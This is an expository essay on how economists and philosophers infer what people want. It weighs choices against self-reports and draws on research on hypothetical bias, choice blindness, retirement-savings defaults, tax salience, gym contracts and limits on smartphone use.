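Hausman's own account also risks being empty. If a total evaluation determines what people choose, saying that Tony went to Bella Napoli because he preferred going there is not very informative. Hausman avoids this by explaining people's preferences among actions in terms of their preferences among the consequences and their beliefs about how likely those consequences are. Tony went to Bella Napoli because he wanted to eat out and thought his favourite place was closed.

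### Mental states without a theory of the brain

Dietrich and List defend mentalism in another way, by asking what economists' best theories require. Their argument has three premises:

1. The best economic theories of decision-making include preferences and beliefs, and could not be true without them.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat the things that our best theories require as real, unless we have reason to doubt the theories.
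3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

Dietrich and List call beliefs and preferences mental states because a belief represents the world from the agent's point of view and a preference motivates her to act. Functionalists hold that playing such a role makes a state mental, but Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing the role is a sign that a state is mental. An economist can accept either claim without knowing anything about brains.

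A behaviourist will probably reject the first premise because, like Gul and Pesendorfer, she thinks a utility function only summarises choices. Dietrich and List admit that whether she is right makes little difference in the simplest case, where someone chooses without uncertainty and with perfect consistency from every possible set of options. Exactly one ranking then fits the person's choices, and it adds nothing to them. In more realistic cases, such as Ruth's, several explanations fit the same choices, and an economist who denies that there is any fact beyond the choices has no reason to look for evidence that would decide between them.

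### Committees, crabs and robots

Guala finds the functionalist solution suspiciously simple. Economists who resist mentalism mostly worry about how much human psychology belongs in a theory they also apply to things other than humans, not about how to define a mental state.

His main example involves someone choosing between three cars:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
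| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, she compares the cars two at a time and picks the one that is better on more features. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. This shortcut makes her preferences form a loop.

Suppose the three features are instead members of a hiring committee, and the cars are three candidates. If the committee votes on two candidates at a time and the majority wins, its preferences form the same loop, even though each member has a consistent ranking and none has taken a shortcut. Presenting the candidates differently won't remove the loop, so the university has to change its voting rules.

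Biologists attribute preferences even more widely. In one experiment, hermit crabs that received electric shocks were slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, or on something that functions like beliefs, and that they can have many different causes. Psychologists can explain those causes in people, but explaining them in committees requires sociologists, and explaining them in robots requires engineers.

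Hausman finds this argument compelling. He now accepts that economists can attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots, and that his own view covers only human preferences. This concession matters because a definition of preference in general can't include the word "mental" if a committee without a mind of its own can have preferences. It makes little difference to Ruth's case, though. Guala agrees that the causes of preference in human beings are mainly psychological, and he takes the phrase "belief-dependent dispositions" from Hausman. Since Hausman counts any ranking that influences choice as an evaluation, he and Guala would probably describe Ruth's preferences in much the same way.

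### What choices and reports are evidence of

If a preference is a state of mind, both choices and reports are evidence of it, and both can mislead. Tony's choice of restaurant suggests that he prefers Bella Napoli, but if a friend asks him on the way, he will say that he would rather be at Vesuvio. In this case his words are better evidence than his choice. If Vincent is with him and politely says that he would have been just as happy at Vesuvio, Vincent's choice is the better evidence. Neither kind of evidence is better by definition, so anyone who follows the choice standard or the report standard has to show that it is more reliable in the case at hand.

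Feelings can be evidence too. In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vincent both give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give, and is sorry the fair won't happen. Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Beck points out that Tony's regret is a reason to think he would give if his neighbours did. A mentalist can easily explain why, since the regret and the willingness to give if others do come from the same attitude. A behaviourist can record that the two tend to go together, but has no obvious reason to expect this before observing it.

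Hausman's view is less favourable to reports than this suggests. According to choice determination, someone who knows what is available never chooses one option while preferring another. Ruth knows her novel is upstairs. If she also knows how the evening will go and picks up her phone anyway, on Hausman's account she prefers the phone at that moment. When she says she wants to read, she may be describing a partial evaluation, such as which activity she finds more worthwhile, or a preference she had that morning and will have again tomorrow.

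Many people would instead say that Ruth prefers reading, all things considered, and gives in to the phone. Hausman recognises that in everyday speech a preference is an overall judgement that other influences on choice can override. He includes those influences in the ranking because economists want to predict what people do from their preferences, beliefs and constraints alone. He also says that the standard model is uninformative when the question is how desire, intention and self-command interact, as it may be in Ruth's case. Guala similarly thinks that preferences can't explain a habit that doesn't respond to costs at all. Ruth's habit is not of that kind if a charge of a few pence per clip would send her upstairs to her book.

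A friend who wants to side with what Ruth says over what she does on her phone therefore can't simply appeal to her preference in Hausman's sense. He could argue that she acted on a false belief, such as expecting to stop after one clip, and her own account would be good evidence of that. If she had no false beliefs, he would have to appeal to something else, such as her welfare or her judgement about how she ought to spend her evenings.

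## The case for asking people what they want

Ruth's friend can defend Ruth's evening of reading without a theory of her welfare by pointing out that Ruth said she wanted it. Under the report standard, we accept her word unless we have a particular reason to doubt it. A practical argument for this standard is that some wants leave no clear trace in a person's choices. Another argument is that people have special authority over their own desires.

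### Wants that choices don't show

Like Anna planning her weekend with Ben, people have preferences among things they never get to choose, and they can often report them. A patient whose clinic stocks only a daily pill can't choose a yearly injection, but she can say whether she would prefer it. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, consider such questions particularly useful for products that do not exist yet. Someone may also want a remote wetland to survive although she will never visit it and can't buy its survival. Economists call its worth to people who don't use it non-use value. According to *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), until recently economists would rely on what people say almost only to measure non-use value.

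People's purchases may not show which feature they paid for. Suppose that in one town, every flat with a short commute also has a good school nearby. Rents show what families will pay for the two together. To separate them, a researcher can ask families about an imaginary flat with a short commute and a poor school. *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices* (2023) treats this freedom to vary one feature at a time as a key advantage of hypothetical questions.

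Reports can also distinguish between different reasons for the same choice, as Nadia's could when she visited the hospital. Further choices might also have revealed Nadia's reason, but sometimes no further choice would help. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes a woman, Norma, who splits a sum of money equally with someone else when the decision is hers, but would prefer a third party to give her everything. An economist might try to reveal this preference by letting her choose between dividing the money and leaving the decision to the third party. But she would feel responsible for that choice too, so she would divide the money herself. As *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* points out, a planner who followed her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split is the best choice to make for her. Norma could tell the planner that she wants all the money, though she might find it embarrassing.

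Finally, people often fail to act on wants that they endorse. Economists usually trust choices with real consequences more than words, but *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) allows that words may be more informative when temptation, social pressure or family bargaining distorts what people do. Ruth's phone is an example of temptation. A man who watches football with his brother-in-law every Saturday may do so because of social pressure and family bargaining. If so, his attendance is a poor guide to how he wants to spend the day.

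### Authority over one's own desires

If Ruth says that her brother wants to read more, a friend can reasonably ask how she knows. If she says that she wants to read more herself, the same question sounds odd. She probably has no evidence to offer, but the friend can believe a sincere statement of this kind without any, unless he has a reason to doubt it.

One explanation for Ruth's authority about what she wants is that she is best placed to observe it. She notices when she thinks about her novel and when she regrets a lost evening, while other people notice only what she shows them. On this view her authority is a matter of degree, and someone who has lived with her for thirty years might sometimes know better. Donald Davidson argued instead that a listener has to work out what a speaker's words mean, whereas we must presume that the speaker generally knows.

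Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), emphasises that people often answer questions about their own attitudes by making up their minds. When a friend asks Ruth how she wants to spend her evenings, she may consider whether novels or videos deserve her time, without searching her memory for past urges. Her answer then describes what she wants and also commits her to it.

The difference shows when she keeps watching videos. If she had only predicted that she would read, her prediction was wrong and she can withdraw it. If she had committed herself to reading, she hasn't lived up to what she said, and a friend who bought her a novel because of it may feel let down. Her phone log doesn't show that she never made the commitment, just as a missed payment doesn't show that nobody owed the money.

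This account doesn't cover every desire. Nobody becomes thirsty by deciding that water is worth drinking, and a person can commit herself to opera and sit through it wanting to go home, so a commitment doesn't by itself mean that she wants the thing. A mentalist might add that Moran is describing something closer to an intention than a desire. But a commitment still bears on what a helper should do. A friend who offers to take Ruth's phone at nine o'clock is helping her do what she committed to, and he has a reason to offer even if she will most want to watch another clip at that time. Much the same is true of an instruction she gives to a builder or an AI system.

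### How economists ask

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe something people can't buy individually, such as the protection of a wetland, and ask what they would pay for it. *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have come to prefer a single yes-or-no question, often in the form of an imaginary referendum. Suppose the question is whether to protect the wetland if every household must then pay 20 in extra tax. A household that values the wetland at 12 would lose 8 if the measure passed, and one that values it at 35 would gain 15. As long as both think their answers might affect the outcome, and neither can avoid the tax, each does best by answering truthfully. A question about a voluntary donation doesn't give people the same reason to be truthful, because someone could say yes to get the appeal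 started and decide later whether to give.

But each answer shows only whether a household's value is above or below 20, so researchers ask different households about different amounts and estimate how values are spread across the population.

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between products or services that differ in several features, usually including price. Researchers then estimate how much each feature counts. Suppose a patient's answers fit a model in which a yearly injection is worth 6 units, a daily pill 2 and no treatment 0, and every 10 she pays takes away 1 unit. At a price *p*, she would accept the injection as long as

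6 − *p*/10 ≥ 0,

so she would pay up to 60 for it. She would pay up to 20 for the pill. Nobody asked her to name a price for either, which many marketing researchers count as an advantage.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) compared hypothetical answers with what people paid when the payment was real. Indirect methods, such as choice experiments, overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. Companies that kept asking customers directly therefore seem to have had the better method, although a pricing textbook quoted in the paper calls the results of direct questioning useless at best.

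Researchers can also ask people how happy or satisfied they expect an option to make them. Economists often use happiness ratings as a substitute for utility, assuming that people choose what they think will make them happiest. Benjamin and colleagues tested this assumption with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and another pays $140,000 and allows six. The researchers asked people which job would give them a happier life and which they would choose.

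On average, the two answers agreed 83 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly in one direction. Among the Denver patients, 12 percent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but would choose the better-paid job, and only 1 percent gave the opposite answers. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including time and friends, money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness.

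Students' choices matched their expectations of happiness most often when little else was at stake. Only 5 percent of students with a view about whether an apple or an orange would make them happier chose the other fruit. When the options were a career that followed their passion and a more practical one, 38 percent chose the career they expected to make them less happy, nearly always the practical one. Students' ratings of other aspects of life helped to explain such choices, particularly sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Only 7 percent said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake.

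The choices in this study were hypothetical too, so Benjamin and colleagues compared two kinds of report, not reports with actual choices. Their results still matter to anyone who follows the report standard, because they show how much the answer depends on which question is asked. A helper who asks what would make someone happier, when he needs to know what she would choose, will get the wrong answer about one time in six. The researchers also asked some people which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28 percent of cases, this differed from the option they said they would choose. Ruth would probably give conflicting answers to these questions too, and her statement that she wants to read looks most like an answer about what she wants herself to choose.

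### When people don't mean what they say

A report can mislead because the speaker doesn't mean it, because she doesn't know why she chose as she did, or because she doesn't know what she wants. These failures need different remedies, and only the third directly defeats the report standard.

Economists have mostly worried about hypothetical answers, which don't commit people to paying. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons of hypothetical and real willingness to pay from 87 studies. On average, the hypothetical amount was 2.11 times the real one. The median was only 1.41, because a minority of very large gaps raised the average. Schmidt and Bijmolt, who looked only at consumer goods, found an average overstatement of 21 percent across 77 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports a pooled ratio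 of 1.79.

Older reviews found a similar midpoint. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of 1.35. Many studies appear in several of these reviews, so the reviews do not independently confirm one another. They do suggest that the typical exaggeration is much smaller than the factor of two or three that economists once took for granted.

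Real payments in these studies are not always a good benchmark. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues reviewed tests of choice experiments in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. In 39 of the tests, the benchmark was another choice experiment with some real consequences. Only seven used natural behaviour that the researchers observed without influencing it.

Researchers have tried many ways of reducing the gap:

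- Cheap talk: warning people, before they answer, that others tend to overstate what they would pay.
- Consequentiality: telling people that their answers may affect a real decision.
- Oaths: asking people to promise to answer honestly.
- Certainty questions: asking how sure people are, and counting only a confident "yes" as a yes.

In Atozou and colleagues' data, the median ratio was 1.08 in comparisons with a remedy and 1.58 in those without one. Some of this difference may be due to other features of the studies, since those with remedies tend to be more recent. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, adjusted for many such features across 131 studies and still found that cheap talk, consequentiality and certainty questions reduced the bias. The result for certainty questions is harder to interpret, because discarding hesitant answers can lower the average without making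 anyone more honest.

Another remedy is to give the answers real consequences, for example by selling participants one of the products they picked. In *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis*, Schramm (2025) combined results from 34 articles and found that this raised the share of correctly predicted choices by 12 percent. This method can't be used for products that don't exist yet or for wetlands that can't be sold.

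Some recent experiments have found no gap. In a study of mandarin oranges in Japan, Aoki and Akai (2022, *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*) estimated that people in the laboratory would pay 0.53 yen to avoid a gram of carbon emissions when the purchase was real and 0.52 yen when it was hypothetical. Fitzgerald (2026, *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*) warns against concluding from such findings that real stakes don't matter. Suppose people would pay 4 for an ordinary jar of coffee whether or not the purchase is real. If the jar has a sustainability label, they say they would pay 6 but actually pay 4.50. A test on the ordinary jar would find no bias, but a survey would overestimate the label's value fourfold, at 2 instead of 0.50.

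How much exaggeration weakens the report standard depends on what the helper wants to know. Someone who says she would pay 14, 28 and 42 for three improvements to her flat, but would really pay 10, 20 and 30, exaggerates by 40 percent but ranks the improvements correctly. A friend deciding which improvement to help her with can rely on that ranking. It would be less reliable if she exaggerated some amounts more than others, and Schmidt and Bijmolt found larger gaps between stated and real willingness to pay for more expensive products and for specialty goods.

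Predictions of yes-or-no choices are similarly uneven. Zhang and colleagues combined ten studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with people's actual decisions about their health, such as whether to have a vaccination. The predictions were right for 89 percent of those who accepted what they were offered and 52 percent of those who declined. If a clinic offered a vaccine to 200 people and 120 accepted, a forecast with this accuracy would include about 107 of those 120 and about 38 of the 80 who declined, so the clinic would order about 145 doses and use 120.

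People who overstate what they would do may be sincere but forget how many other things their money has to buy, or answer without much thought. But when a report is merely polite, flattering or careless, the remedy is to get a more serious one, for example by asking in private or giving the answer consequences. Such answers don't defeat the report standard, because an answer people don't mean is not their own account of what they want.

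### Not knowing why

Psychologists have found a different weakness in what people say about their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers favoured the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

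Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a general theory of what usually causes it. A shopper knows that people choose stockings for their knit or sheerness, so she says she chose hers for the knit. Outsiders who had only heard an experiment described often gave the same explanations as the participants.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking failure, which they called choice blindness. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three occasions he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch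 immediately in 13 percent of these trials, and the detection rate was no more than 26 percent even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues used the method in a supermarket in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, and then sampled their favourite again while explaining what they liked about it. The jars had secret compartments, so the second sample was the one they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

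These experiments are strong evidence that people can give confident and false reasons for their choices, but weaker evidence that people don't know what they want. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a person knows more than an observer about her own emotions, evaluations and plans, though they doubted her account of the causes. If Ruth says that she wants to read because it calms her, she may be wrong that it calms her but right that she wants to read.

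The stockings are a greater problem for the choice standard. The shoppers' explanations were wrong, but an observer who relied on their selections would also be wrong, because he would attribute to them a preference for one of four identical products.

A mistake about causes can still matter indirectly. A shopper who wants the right-hand pair because she thinks it is better made would probably stop caring which she got if she learned that all the pairs were the same. If Ruth says she watches videos because she is tired, a friend may persuade her to start her evenings earlier and find that nothing changes. Questioning her more closely wouldn't have prevented this, because she would have repeated her theory. She could test the theory by changing one thing at a time, leaving the phone in the kitchen on some evenings and finishing work earlier on others.

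### Not knowing what one wants

Sometimes people are wrong about the want itself, or have no settled want to report. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked Swedish voters about 12 political issues shortly before an election. The researchers secretly altered some of the answers to favour the opposing side, then asked the voters to explain them. Voters who missed a change could end up defending a policy they had opposed minutes earlier, which is more than a lapse of memory. They detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent of voters accepted the altered overall score as their own.

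Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when asked for one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews several kinds of evidence for this. People are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are the same. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

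The difference between choosing and pricing is easiest to see with gambles. Suppose one ticket gives a 90 percent chance of winning 10 and another gives a 10 percent chance of winning 90. Each pays 9 on average. In experiments from 1971 onwards, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer kind of ticket but demand more money to part with the riskier kind. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding by using real money and careful controls, but they found the same reversals.

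Constructed preferences are therefore a problem for the choice standard as well. In Grether and Plott's experiment, both the choices and the prices could have real consequences, so an economist can't resolve the conflict between them by adding real stakes. Kanwal and Tran also discuss evidence that choosing can change a preference, because people come to value what they chose more highly and what they rejected less. Similarly, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, found that people who had accepted a switched photograph as their own choice were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. An observer who saw only the second choice would have recorded a preference that the experimenter had helped create.

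Real stakes do make some difference. According to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, seeing an irrelevant figure beforehand affects what people say they would pay but not what they actually pay. This favours choices over statements as evidence of how much someone would spend on an ordinary product. Choices have no such advantage with the gambles, where people reverse their preferences even when real money is at stake.

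Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes preferences mostly when they are weak or uncertain to begin with, so the problem is smaller for firm preferences. Most people have no firm preference between two strangers' faces, and they may have none between an apple and an orange. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, 37 percent of the students said that the choice of fruit would make no difference to their happiness. A survey can include that answer, but someone who has to take a piece of fruit must pick one. Ruth's desire to read seems firmer, because she has expressed it repeatedly without prompting and buys novels with her own money.

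Ruth could still be wrong, because people find it hard to foresee how much they will want something in a different state. In most experiments, people overstate what they would pay for things they like. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* reports the opposite for things they dislike. Participants bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when they might really have to eat them than when the question was hypothetical. This suggests that people answering calmly may underestimate an aversion they will feel later. Ruth may similarly overestimate at breakfast how much she will feel like reading after work.

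She needs to experience what she thinks she wants and then answer again. An oath or a promise of privacy would not help, since she already means what she says. A friend could also ask the question in different words on different days. If her answers changed with the wording, he would have no settled want to defer to, and her phone log would not supply one. If they stayed the same, she could try a week of evenings with the phone switched off. If the novel then bored her, her original report would have been wrong, and her friend would most likely learn this from her.

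## When choices misrepresent what people want

A worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may do so because she wants to be safe. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a fund spread across many companies. An observer who follows the choice standard might instead conclude that she likes risk, since she could lose both her job and her pension if the firm had one bad year.

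Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which choices are poor evidence of what people want:

- Passive choice: people often keep a default that someone else picked for them.
- Complexity: people put off hard choices, avoid complicated options or misjudge them. At the end of 2005, an American investor could choose among 8,454 mutual funds.
- Limited experience: most people retire only once, so they can't learn from having saved too little. They do learn about credit cards. New cardholders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones.
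- Marketing by third parties: some funds that track the same share index charge about ten times as much as others, partly because of branding.
- Choices over time: people weigh costs and benefits differently when some come now and others later.

These conditions give reason to suspect that a choice was a mistake, but they don't prove it. The economist Bernheim warns that attempts to prove it can be circular, because analysts count a choice as mistaken when it conflicts with the person's "true preferences" and then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistaken. Researchers have tried to avoid this circularity by pointing to contradictory choices, a false belief, the person's willingness to pay to have her choices restricted, or her own report that she chose badly.

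### Staying with the default

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea 2000) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its retirement savings plan. Employees hired before April 1998 had to enrol themselves. The company enrolled later hires automatically, put 3 percent of their pay into a money market fund and let them change the rate or leave the plan at any time. The table compares people hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after, when each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months.

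| | Had to enrol | Enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the plan | 37% | 86% |
| Participants contributing exactly 3% | 11% | 76% |
| Average contribution of participants | 7.4% of pay | 4.4% of pay |

The earlier group had been eligible for only about three months at that point, but a year later just 49 percent had joined. Madrian and Shea also estimate that the default kept about 12 percent of the new employees at a 3 percent contribution when they would otherwise have picked a different rate.

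The two groups were similar and had much the same plan, so many employees would apparently have been in the plan under one procedure but not the other. Both outcomes can't reflect what these employees want, but the contradiction doesn't show which one is misleading. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that required new employees to choose whether to enrol, with no default. Enrolment there fell between the usual rates for the two procedures, slightly closer to the rate under automatic enrolment, which suggests that many people who fail to enrol do want to save. Some employees say so themselves. In a survey at another company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

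Other researchers have found the same short-run effect many times. A review by Laibson, Madrian and Choi found that participation rose by between 26 and 91 percentage points. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports a rise of 40 points in an experiment with employees in Afghanistan, as large as the effect of adding 50 percent to whatever people saved. The paper attributes the rise mainly to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through a savings plan.

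Recent studies have lowered estimates of the long-run effect of defaults. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel. After 12 months, automatic enrolment had the effect that earlier studies had found, but by 36 months the average gain in savings was modest. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic annual increases in contributions, or both. They estimate that these policies raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income; the assumptions of early research would have given 2.6 percent. The effect is smaller partly because employees who are not automatically enrolled increase their contributions on their own, and because people change jobs often and withdraw much of the money when they leave.

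These findings support the sceptic's suspicion that apparent mistakes reflect costs or tastes that the researcher left out. Choukhmane can reproduce the pattern by assuming that the effort of changing one's contribution is equivalent to a cost of about $250. Earlier studies needed an implausible cost of thousands of dollars. The figure is lower because, as Choukhmane points out, someone who doesn't contribute now can make up for it later. On this account, a new employee who hasn't enrolled is sensibly putting off a chore, and it is too early to conclude that she doesn't want to save.

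But a $250 cost could itself partly reflect a mistake. Suppose an employee finds the trouble of enrolling as bad as losing $125, and gives future benefits only half their proper weight. If she can enrol only today, she will do so only if the benefit exceeds $250, because she counts only half of it. Someone without this bias who finds the paperwork twice as unpleasant will make the same decision. Their choices would differ if they could decide in advance, because the biased employee would then enrol for any benefit above $125.

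The small inconvenience of switching also doesn't easily explain why some people stay at the default. Laibson and Beshears (2025) report on a plan with a default contribution of 12 percent of income, in which the employer matched only contributions above 12 percent. A quarter of employees were still at the default a year after joining. Their average income was about a third lower than one would expect from how other employees' contributions varied with pay. For a worker earning $30,000, the default moves $3,600 a year from spending money into savings. She still owns the money, but it would be rash to infer that she wanted to save so much.

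### Taxes missing from the price tag

When two choices conflict, it helps to know which one the person understood better. American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. For *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft put tags showing the price with tax on some of the products in a Californian supermarket for three weeks. Demand for those products fell by about 8 percent relative to other products and other stores, although nobody was paying more than before. Most customers who answered a survey knew which goods were taxed, so the tags mainly reminded them of the tax.

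Suppose a shopper values a bottle of shampoo at $5.20. The tag says $5.00, and a tax of 7.375 percent brings the price to $5.37. She buys the bottle when the tag leaves out the tax, but not when the tag includes it. Anyone who inferred from her purchase that she would rather have the shampoo than $5.37 would overestimate its value to her by at least 17 cents. Here we can tell that the purchase is the choice to discount, because she made it with the wrong price in mind.

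The sceptic can answer that working out the tax on shampoo isn't worth the effort. *Attention Variation and Welfare* (2018), by Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones, used an online shopping experiment with 2,998 people to test how attention varies with the stakes. At ordinary tax rates, people reacted as if the tax were only a quarter of its real size. When the researchers tripled the rates, people reacted as if the tax were nearly half its real size. This is roughly what one would expect if shoppers save their effort for larger sums. Ignoring the tax may then be a reasonable habit, but the resulting purchases are still a misleading measure of what the shopper would give up for the shampoo.

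### Plans that people don't keep

Economists often model present bias by multiplying everything in the future by a number β between 0 and 1. Beshears and colleagues give an example with β = ½. An investment costs 4 on the day someone makes it and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. When both the cost and the benefit lie ahead, she values the investment at

−½(4) + ½(6) = 1,

so she plans to make it. On the day itself the cost counts in full, and its value to her is

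−4 + ½(6) = −1,

so she doesn't. If she can't bind herself, she may make the same plan next month and break it again.

If she also fails to foresee this, she will buy things she doesn't use. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit, and they overpaid by about $600 each over their membership.

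An observer could infer from the contract that these members wanted to exercise often, or from their attendance that they didn't much want to. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people overestimated how often they would go when they joined, perhaps because they overestimated their self-control. Their choice of contract therefore doesn't show that they preferred paying $17 a visit to paying $10, just as Tony's walk to Bella Napoli didn't show that he preferred its pizza.

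This comparison leaves out an advantage of a flat fee, which is that each further visit is free. A member who knows she is lazy might gladly pay an extra $7 a visit for that encouragement. But members also tended to keep paying for about two months after their last visit. Encouragement doesn't explain those payments well. The members seem more likely to have forgotten to cancel or believed they would soon go back.

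False beliefs are the best grounds for calling a choice a mistake, because an observer can check a prediction against what happened without first deciding what the person really wanted. These grounds are limited, though. If a gym member overestimated how often she would go, we can conclude that she chose the wrong contract, but not whether she was wrong to stay at home on the evenings she did.

### Limits on a phone

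In spring 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for the experiment closest to Ruth's case, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021). Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start.

For three weeks, the researchers paid a random group of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a 39 percent reduction. After the payments ended, they still used them 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that, so some of the use was habit. But the response to payment doesn't show that anyone had been making a mistake. Someone who gets $2 worth of pleasure from an hour of browsing has good reason to browse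 when it is free and to give up that hour for $2.50.

A separate random draw let some participants set daily limits on each app. A limit pays nothing and only takes an option away, so a person with no self-control problem has little reason to want one. In the final weeks, 78 percent of this group still had limits strict enough to affect them. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, participants wanted at least $4.20 to switch the limits off for three weeks.

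Mistaken beliefs explain little of this. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. They mostly knew how much they would use the apps, and many wished they would use them less. Before the limits and payments began, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount, and nearly all the rest said they used them too much.

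Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day (31 percent) less if they had no self-control problems. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that the estimated reduction is below 10 minutes for 22 percent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 percent. An observer who assumed that everyone wanted to use social media a third less would therefore be wrong about many people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also warn that the data come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and that the surveys guided participants through setting their limits. Offering the limits without guidance would probably have had a smaller effect.

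A study by Mariana Carrera and others suggests that some people may accept a restriction by accident or to please a researcher. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who valued the limits more also reported more signs of addiction.

### Choice against choice

Demand for a commitment device, a tool that restricts a person's later options, does not prove what the person really wants, because breaking a limit is also a choice. In one study, most participants with limits could override them, either at once or after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Their limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had always kept to them. Their use actually fell by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because they overrode limits they had chosen.

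Suppose Ruth, planning her week on Sunday, values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of videos at 3. On Tuesday night she has her phone in her hand, and temptation raises the value she gives videos to 7, so she watches them. If Sunday's numbers measure how much she wants each activity, watching leaves her 2 points worse off than reading. If Tuesday's numbers do, an app that blocked the videos would leave her 2 points worse off. Under both accounts, we would expect her to set a limit on Sunday and try to get around it on Tuesday, so we can't tell from those choices which account is right.

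In their model, Allcott and colleagues treat the extra 4 as temptation and judge people's use by what they would have chosen in advance. This has some merit, since a person planning ahead isn't distracted by a buzzing phone. But she may also forget how tired she will be, and so undervalue an evening that takes no effort. Asking Ruth which of her choices should count won't help if she answers on Sunday, because she will answer as a planner. Bernheim would leave such a conflict unresolved where both choices deserve respect.

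Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of mindless economics, offered the sceptic a way to deny that there is any conflict. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they let a person have preferences between menus as well as between the things on them. Resisting the most tempting option on a menu has a cost, which she avoids if the option isn't there. With the numbers above:

| Ruth's evening | Value to her |
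|---|---|
| Reads, with no phone available | 5 |
| Watches videos | 3 |
| Reads, while resisting the phone | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Ruth would pay up to 2 to have the phone locked away. Once the phone is in her hand, she is better off watching than struggling not to. All her choices fit one stable ranking, and none of them is a mistake. An observer who knows only her phone log will still misunderstand her, because the log doesn't include the evening she would like best.

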